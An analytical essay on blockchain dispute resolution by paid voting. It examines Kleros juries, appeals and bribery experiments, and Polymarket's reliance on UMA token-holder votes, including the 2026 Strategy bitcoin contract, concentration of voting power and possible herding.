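Larger juries make it more likely that the verdict matches the view of most token holders. If each vote is an independent draw from the token pool, the chance that a wrong answer wins is as follows:

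| Share of tokens behind the wrong answer | Jury of 3 | Jury of 7 | Jury of 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 99% |

Appeals therefore defend well against a briber who has bought a few jurors or a minority of the tokens. But when most token holders share a mistake, appeals make matters worse, because a large jury will almost never get the answer right by luck, as a small one sometimes will.

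Appeals can also dilute expertise. A case that starts in a specialist court may move to a more general one, whose jurors might not be able to judge, say, a Korean translation. Under the most general court's policy, jurors in that position should uphold the earlier ruling unless they see evidence of an attack. This protects the specialists' verdict from people who know less, but it also makes an appeal unlikely to correct the specialists' honest mistakes.

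Deposits are supposed to discourage jurors from voting without reading the file. For example, careful jurors on a jury of three might match the final ruling 90% of the time, while a lazy juror who always gives the most common answer matches it 70% of the time. In the model of Lesaege and colleagues, with a fee of 10, the lazy juror loses money on average only if the deposit is more than about 35. With a deposit of 100, she loses about 15 per case. But the calculation assumes that the other jurors are careful. If all of them always give the most common answer, they collect their fees without reading anything, unless someone appeals. Jurors could plausibly be tempted to do this, since about 70% of all votes in the court's first public trial were for the same answer, according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*.

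### Dispute 94

In that 2018 trial, jurors judged whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog from a well-known internet joke. Kleros used the trial to test the P + epsilon attack with real money. The attackers submitted pictures of a cat and offered bribes through contracts that would pay automatically. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports the results.

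Appeals make the attack expensive. If every other juror takes the bribe and a later jury overturns the bribed verdict, the one honest juror collects all the others' deposits. To outbid that reward, the attacker has to promise every juror slightly more than it. With a deposit of 100 per juror, that means committing about 600 for a jury of three, 4,200 for seven and 390,600 for 63.

In dispute 94, the attacker avoided this by offering the bribe only to jurors in whichever round turned out to be the last. The case went through five appeals, the most that the trial allowed, so jurors in the sixth round knew that the offer applied to them. For them, voting "doge" was the safe choice, as in the builder's table. They voted as follows:

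| Round | Bribe for voting "doge" | "Doge" | "Not doge" | Share voting "doge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Not yet available | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 3–5 | Payable only if the round proved to be the last | 30 | 69 | 30% |
| 6 | Guaranteed if "doge" lost | 24 | 98 | 20% |

The attack failed in the round where, according to the theory, it should have succeeded. Support for "doge" was higher in rounds 3 to 5, when voting for it was riskier. Across all the disputes with a guaranteed bribe, jurors sided with the attacker in only 33 of 163 votes.

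Kleros calculates that if half of the tokens belonged to people who would take the bribe, the chance of so few votes would be less than one in a million. But that calculation treats the votes as independent, and only 49 addresses held tokens in the trial. Of the ten jurors who voted more than once in these cases, eight always voted the same way. Kleros recognises that dispute 94 was more like a census of a few dozen enthusiasts than a random sample.

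Those enthusiasts wanted the project to succeed. Some jurors may not have understood the bribe, or may have suspected a trap in the attacker's contract. Several said the bribes were too small, and one refused an extra payment of 1 but accepted 300. The trial therefore shows that a friendly group will turn down small bribes to call a cat a dog, but it is much weaker evidence about how strangers would rule on a large insurance claim.

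Dispute 75 shows that an appeal can reverse a wrong ruling, but only if someone pays for it. The attacker won the first two rounds, which ruled that a cat was a doge. A member of the community then paid for a third round, in which nobody offered a bribe, and the attacker lost 14–0.

By late 2022, 779 jurors had resolved 1,365 disputes, according to Sharma, in *Kleros*, an essay by a member of the Kleros cooperative. These totals don't show how often jurors vote with the majority or how often appeals overturn a ruling. Even a high rate of agreement would prove little, because Kleros pays jurors to vote with the majority.

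### Is a verdict only a guess?

Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel argued in *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026) that rulings by Kleros and similar systems are not arbitral awards. The distinction matters because courts in more than 170 jurisdictions will enforce an arbitral award, though it matters less when the contract already holds the disputed money and pays the winner automatically.

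They first argue that most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the right answer were obvious. This is too strong, because parties can have other reasons not to settle. A programmer who never delivered the website may refuse to return the money because suing him would cost more than the job was worth, even though strangers reading the file might all see at once that he is in the wrong. But many disputes are hard, and for those Lesaege and colleagues reply only that some answers will still seem more likely than others. That gives jurors a way to agree, as Schelling's voters did when they followed a one-vote lead, but it doesn't make the agreed answer fair.

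Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel make a stronger argument about what they call "phony focal points". If jurors believe that most of them share a prejudice or a misreading of the contract, the payment encourages each of them to vote accordingly, including those who know better. Tan's *Kleros*, an essay published in 2022 by the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal, had made a similar point with a rule schoolchildren share: if you can't solve a multiple-choice question, pick C. If most jurors followed that rule, they would be paid for doing so, even though it has nothing to do with which answer is right.

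Sharma, replying to Tan, accepts that irrational verdicts are possible but thinks that evidence, well-written policies and a diverse pool of jurors make them unlikely. Policies probably help, because people who are paid for agreeing with each other give extra weight to public information, such as a court's policy. If the policy requires the website to include a working payment page, jurors can check the page and expect others to do the same.

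A policy that asks for "professional quality" leaves jurors guessing again, and even a precise rule can have two plausible readings. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, an analysis of another case from the trial, compares the literal meaning of the rules with their purpose. It notes that arguments from purpose are weaker because they rest on assumptions about what the rule-makers intended. A juror who has to match strangers' votes may therefore prefer the literal reading even if she thinks it unfair.

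Diversity helps less than Sharma suggests. It makes one group's prejudice less likely to dominate a jury, but a misconception that most people share will survive in a diverse pool, and appeals will then confirm it. Kleros's researchers seem to take the problem seriously. In a conference talk, *Peer Prediction and Schelling-Point Oracles*, George (2025) explored whether Kleros could safely adopt methods that look for "surprisingly popular" answers from expert minorities.

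Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel also say that arbitrators weigh arguments while these systems only count votes. This is partly unfair to Kleros, which hides votes but not arguments. Sharma says that jurors can publish their analyses and that some debate cases in chat groups. But a juror who is paid for agreement gains just as much by persuading the others of a wrong answer as of a right one. Her written reasons may not reveal this, because they needn't be her real reasons for voting that way. Lesaege and colleagues also point out that no contract can distinguish a thoughtful justification from random text.

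Finally, they claim that guessing would not be judging even if the guesses were always right. That may well settle what a court should call the verdict, but a correct guess is as good as a judgment for someone who only wants to know whether the roof was late. Her difficulty is that she can't tell from the verdict whether the jurors studied the photographs or followed a rumour about how others would vote.

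Sharma complains that critics haven't presented evidence that Kleros's verdicts are unjust, and that they hold it to a standard that ordinary judges, who have their own biases, don't meet. He has a point, but Kleros needs evidence too. Sharma welcomed Tan's proposal to give one group a case with an obvious but unjust focal point and another group the same case without it. The experiment would also need to pay half of each group a flat fee, because the focal point might mislead people however they are paid. If it misled jurors paid for agreement more than those paid a flat fee, the payment would be the cause.

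## What happened when disputed bets were settled by majority vote?

Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, uses a Schelling game to settle its hardest disputes. Customers buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a question. Each share pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so a "Yes" price of 80 cents means traders see roughly an 80% chance of "Yes". When traders disagree about who won, the decision can go to UMA, an oracle whose voters own a digital token of the same name.

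These votes have settled some very large bets. When a vote goes wrong, it is hard to tell why, because voters may be following each other, protecting their own bets, or reading an unclear rule in good faith.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

According to Polymarket's *Resolution* and UMA's documentation, a contract goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
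2. Anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which also stands unless somebody challenges it.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They first debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service.
5. The voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 to reveal them, much as in SchellingCoin. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked.
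6. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens take part and at least 65% of all staked tokens support it. Otherwise the question goes to another round, and UMA can delete it after four failed rounds.

The $750 bond required to take a dispute to a vote discourages idle challenges but hardly affects anyone with a large bet. Someone who takes a dispute to a vote and wins gets her bond back plus half of her opponent's, a gain of $375. If she loses, she forfeits the $750. Someone with no shares should therefore challenge only if she thinks her chance of winning is above two-thirds. But someone with 700,000 "Yes" shares should challenge a "No" even if her chance is one in five hundred.

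UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system that it introduced in 2023, gives a penalty of 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote. (This was the rate at launch, and UMA can change it.) "Wrong" means different from the winning answer. The penalties go to the voters who chose that answer, in proportion to their stakes. For someone who has staked 100,000 tokens, the formula works out as follows:

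| Share of staked tokens behind the winning answer | Tokens lost if she is outvoted or absent | Tokens gained if she is in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 54 |
| 87% | 100 | 15 |
| 98% | 100 | 2 |

When nearly everyone agrees, voting with the majority earns almost nothing, but voting against it costs as much as in any other vote. Abstaining costs the same as being outvoted, so an undecided voter does best to vote as they expect most others to.

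These sums are small compared with what voters earn just for staking. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* lists that payment as 0.155 tokens a second for all stakers together, or about 4.9 million a year. According to a proposal to cut the payments, published on Goverland, a site for such votes, voters used about 18.4 million tokens in an average vote in December 2024. If the payments were split among that many tokens, each would earn about 27% a year. A holder would have to be wrong or absent about 270 times in a year to lose all of those earnings.

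The penalty therefore matters most to people with no bet on the result. They have little else to gain or lose, so even a small fine may decide how they vote. A voter with a stake worth $100,000 who also owns 10,000 "Yes" shares loses $100 if she is outvoted, but a "Yes" result is worth $10,000 to her. Even if she expects "No" to win, she has a financial reason to vote "Yes" as long as she sees at least about a 1% chance that her vote will decide the result.

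UMA justifies the system by saying that people who don't collude are most likely to agree on the truth, and that sealing the votes makes each holder vote independently. But the page where UMA explains this also directs holders to Discord, where they discuss disputes at length and can learn how others plan to vote.

### Thirty-two bitcoins

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more than 840,000 bitcoins. In the spring of 2026, traders on Polymarket bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May. The contract would pay "Yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, according to Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The rules named information from the company and the blockchain as the main source, and a consensus of credible reporting as a second.

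On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, according to The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026). The contract was still open for trading. Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm that held "Yes" shares itself, says the price of "Yes" jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought about 700,000 shares at around 76 cents, expecting an easy profit.

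At 1 p.m. New York time, Polymarket posted a clarification stating that no source had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". Within seconds, a "Yes" share was worth less than a cent.

Traders then twice challenged a proposed answer of "No". According to Crypto Valley Journal (2026), voters could choose "No" if they thought the announcement mattered, "Yes" if they thought the sale itself mattered, or "Too Early" if they thought the rules were too vague. "No" won. Contracts on whether Strategy would sell by 30 June or by 31 December paid "Yes" without dispute, so the sale itself was not in doubt.

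Reported trading volume on the May contract ranges from over $60 million in Crypto Valley Journal to $301 million in Galaxy. Volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so it doesn't show how much the losers lost. One trader said he lost $500,000.

### Two readings of the rule

Traders who bought "Yes" said the company had met the rule's condition by selling. The rule also listed the company as a source, and the company's filing dated the sale before the deadline. The rule did not require an announcement by 31 May. One trader added that if silence on 31 May had been enough for "No", Polymarket should have closed the contract that night instead of letting people trade into the next day.

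Those who favoured "No" argued that a contract must be settled on the information available at its deadline, and that on 31 May there was no evidence of a sale. This argument has some merit, because if later evidence counted, nobody could safely pay out on "No" when the company might reveal a sale months afterwards.

The first reading seems clearly better to me as a matter of language, but the rule left a real gap.

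Naming a source for the evidence doesn't set a deadline for publishing it. A bet on how much a film earns by Sunday night is still valid if the studio publishes the figure on Monday. Polymarket could have avoided this ambiguity by stating at the start how long after the deadline it would wait for evidence.

Two "Yes" holders sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July (*Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*). According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they allege that the clarification changed the question from whether Strategy had sold to whether anyone had confirmed the sale in time. They also allege that Polymarket controls the results more than its use of UMA suggests, because it wrote the rules, posted the clarification and accepted the outcome.

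### Did the clarification become the focal point?

Polymarket very probably influenced the vote. The price of "Yes" fell from about 80 cents to less than one cent after 1 p.m. on 1 June, although nothing about the sale had changed. Traders evidently already expected the voters to follow Polymarket before anyone had voted.

The clarification was also ideal public information. Suppose a holder of 100,000 tokens was 90% sure that the sale should count. If she expected "No" to win, she would lose 100 tokens by voting "Yes" and wouldn't change the result. In Kleros, she might have hoped that a larger jury would reverse the result and reward her, but a UMA vote is normally final. The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket has rarely overruled UMA.

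However, a voter could follow the clarification without caring what anyone else did. Polymarket tells voters to consider clarifications, so a conscientious voter might treat one as an official interpretation of the rules. Another conscientious voter might ignore it, because Polymarket also says that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". The fall in the price shows how traders expected voters to vote, but not why voters voted that way.

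Galaxy claims that UMA voters treat clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. Galaxy held "Yes" shares, so it had a reason to blame the clarification, and "never" is probably too strong, since Polymarket said that an earlier vote, on a Ukrainian minerals deal, had gone against its clarification. Clarifications can still serve as a focal point without a perfect record, as long as voters expect most of the others to follow them.

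### Minerals, a suit and a permanent peace

The minerals contract was a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal with the United States before April 2025. UMA's voters settled it as "Yes" in March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until the end of April. Crypto Valley Journal says that one actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way in March.

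That actor couldn't have won alone, because the 65% rule meant that holders of at least another 40% of the staked tokens had to vote the same way. Some may have had their own bets, and some may have thought "Yes" was right. Others may have heard how a very large holder would vote and decided not to be on the losing side. Someone with a quarter of the votes can therefore influence other voters too, if they learn in time how that person will vote.

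A dispute later in 2025 was about the meaning of a word. Traders had bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. Galaxy puts the contract's volume at $237 million. He appeared at a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, but the voters settled on "No". They needed a definition of "suit", and the contract didn't supply a good one. Everyone could look at the same photographs, so voters weren't leaving out evidence that only they had.

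The contract on peace with Iran required a permanent end to hostilities. The United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, so the outcome depended on whether that agreement counted as permanent. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported on 15 June that the decision was up to UMA's token holders. Most people want to know whether peace will last, but nobody can observe that on the day of an agreement, so voters can only judge whether the agreement claims to be permanent.

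### Who votes

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of a year of votes, using data from Polymarket and the blockchain. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half of the votes.

The first two figures are minimums, since a voter can bet through an account that nobody can trace to her. They show that some voters had a chance to profit from their own votes, but not how often they took it. A dispute counts among the 300 even if only one voter had a bet on it, and that voter held few tokens and bet little. To show that voters with bets changed a result, we would need to know how many tokens they held, which way they had bet, and whether the other side would have won without them.

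James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that Risk Labs had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He blamed the complaints on a small number of traders who had lost money. Their losses give them a reason to complain but don't show that their complaints are wrong.

A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. By that count, token holders vote on very few bets. But the figure doesn't measure how often bets are settled wrongly, and it counts a contract worth a few hundred dollars the same as one worth hundreds of millions. The votes also influence contracts that never reach them, because anyone who proposes an answer has to consider how token holders would vote if someone challenged it.

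One voter, who calls himself "Scout", defended betting on disputes he helped to settle. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that votes on behalf of holders who pool their tokens. The startup fired him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. He told the Journal that voters without a bet spent five minutes at most on a dispute, while people like him had a reason to research it properly.

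He is probably right about the effort. A holder who risks 0.1% of her stake has little reason to spend an evening studying the definition of a ceasefire. But a bet rewards a voter if the result she bet on wins, whether or not it is correct. She therefore has a good reason to find out what the result will be before she bets, and if she has a large vote, she can also try to bring it about. Paying disinterested people properly to read the evidence would avoid both problems, though somebody would have to choose them and check their work.

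UMA.rocks accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes, and some traders use it to predict how the whole vote will go. That could make it a focal point even if its committee had no bets.

### When half the votes move together

Cross summarises a Bloomberg analysis that found nine wallets cast about half of all the tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years. These wallets almost always voted together and on the winning side.

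There may be an innocent explanation. If most disputes have a clear answer, careful voters will usually agree with each other and win. But a block of that size reduces the value of having many voters. Suppose the block holds half of the staked tokens and votes as one, and it reads a difficult contract correctly 60% of the time. The other voters are independent, and 60% of their tokens also go to the correct answer. (This is an original calculation, and it assumes that everyone votes.)

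| | Block is right | Block is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the correct answer | 80% | 30% |
| Tokens for the wrong answer | 20% | 70% |

The block's answer always passes the 65% threshold, so the vote is right only 60% of the time, as if one person had decided it. If hundreds of equally accurate voters had held equal shares and voted independently, the correct answer would almost always have received more votes, though often not enough to reach 65%.

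### Conformity, bets and wording

Ambiguous wording seems to be behind most of these disputes, because both the followers and the bettors can use it. If the question is who won a football match, a voter who bet on the losing team will struggle to persuade anyone else to vote with her. If the question is whether a truce with Lebanon's government counts as one with Hezbollah, she can make a respectable case for either answer. UMA's voters decided that the truce did count, with 87% of tokens in favor.

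But the three causes would leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Voters privately prefer one answer but vote for the one they expect to win | Private opinions and predictions of the vote, collected before the debate |
| Money at stake | Voters with shares favour their own side more than similar voters without shares | Votes matched to bets, including when each voter placed them |
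| Ambiguous wording | People with no bet and no penalty disagree about the answer | A survey of outside readers who see only the rules and the evidence |

The timing of bets matters because a voter may have bought "Yes" shares after deciding that "Yes" was correct. In that case her vote and her bet will match even though the bet didn't influence her. Shares she bought before anyone disputed the contract are a better test of influence, although she may have read the rules the same way from the start.

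The dispute over the Strategy contract began with its wording, and the clarification then gave voters an obvious answer. Some traders accused voters of protecting their own "No" shares. Voters may have done this, but judging by the price, the clarification alone would probably have been enough to decide the vote.

### What a near-unanimous vote can't show

Both honest agreement and herding can produce a lopsided vote. If the rules are clear, 98 out of 100 voters with equal stakes might read the contract separately and decide on "No". If the rules are unclear, perhaps only 55 would choose "No" on their own, but all 100 may vote for it once they expect everyone else to. The unanimous vote would be less useful than the 98-to-2 vote, despite its wider margin.

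UMA's rules also make lopsided results more likely. An answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win, so an evenly split vote goes to another round, where voters know from the first round which side is ahead. The first round is therefore better evidence of what voters thought independently, though even they have usually followed the debate on Discord.

Surveying independent readers of a contract can help show whether voters made up their own minds. If the readers split 55 to 45, 100 voters judging independently would almost never split 98 to 2. The survey would then rule out independent judgement, but it wouldn't identify why the voters agreed. They could have been influenced by a bet, a bribe, the penalty, or a clarification they felt bound to follow.

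Before the debate, UMA could privately ask voters which answer they think is right and which they expect to win. If many said "Yes" was right but expected "No" to win, and then voted "No", that would be strong evidence of conformity. UMA could also exempt a random group of voters from the penalty. If they voted differently from the rest, the penalty would be the likely reason. If both groups voted the same way, the clarification might still explain their votes, which UMA could check by showing it to only half of a group of outside readers.

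This would show how often the voters were guessing what other people would say, though it wouldn't settle whether the Oxford critics of blockchain courts are right that such voting isn't judging.

### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

Polymarket has mostly tried to send fewer questions to a vote. In May 2026 its documentation listed UMA as its only way of settling contracts. Polymarket has since switched to Chainlink, a service that supplies price data to blockchains, for bets on whether a price will rise or fall. A program compares the average price at the start and the end, so the same data always give the same answer and nobody has to vote.

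A new version of Polymarket's software can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). The company tentatively planned to use it for new contracts from 2 November. Automatic settlement works well for prices, but it would have helped with the Strategy contract only if someone had first decided whether the program should use the date of the sale or the date of the filing.

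An earlier change, in August 2025, created a list of 37 addresses approved to propose answers. This may prevent careless proposals, but Crypto Valley Journal notes that it did not address the concentration of votes. Polymarket and Risk Labs had also planned to improve or replace the voting process. Eigen Labs, their partner on the project, told Bloomberg that the work was "on pause", Cross reports.

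Galaxy wants Polymarket to fix the rules when a contract opens, state whether the event or its confirmation counts, and ban later clarifications that change this. These changes would have prevented the Strategy dispute with almost no effort. Galaxy also proposes barring people from voting on contracts they have bet on, but that would be much harder to enforce while voters are anonymous, since anyone can bet from one wallet and vote from another.
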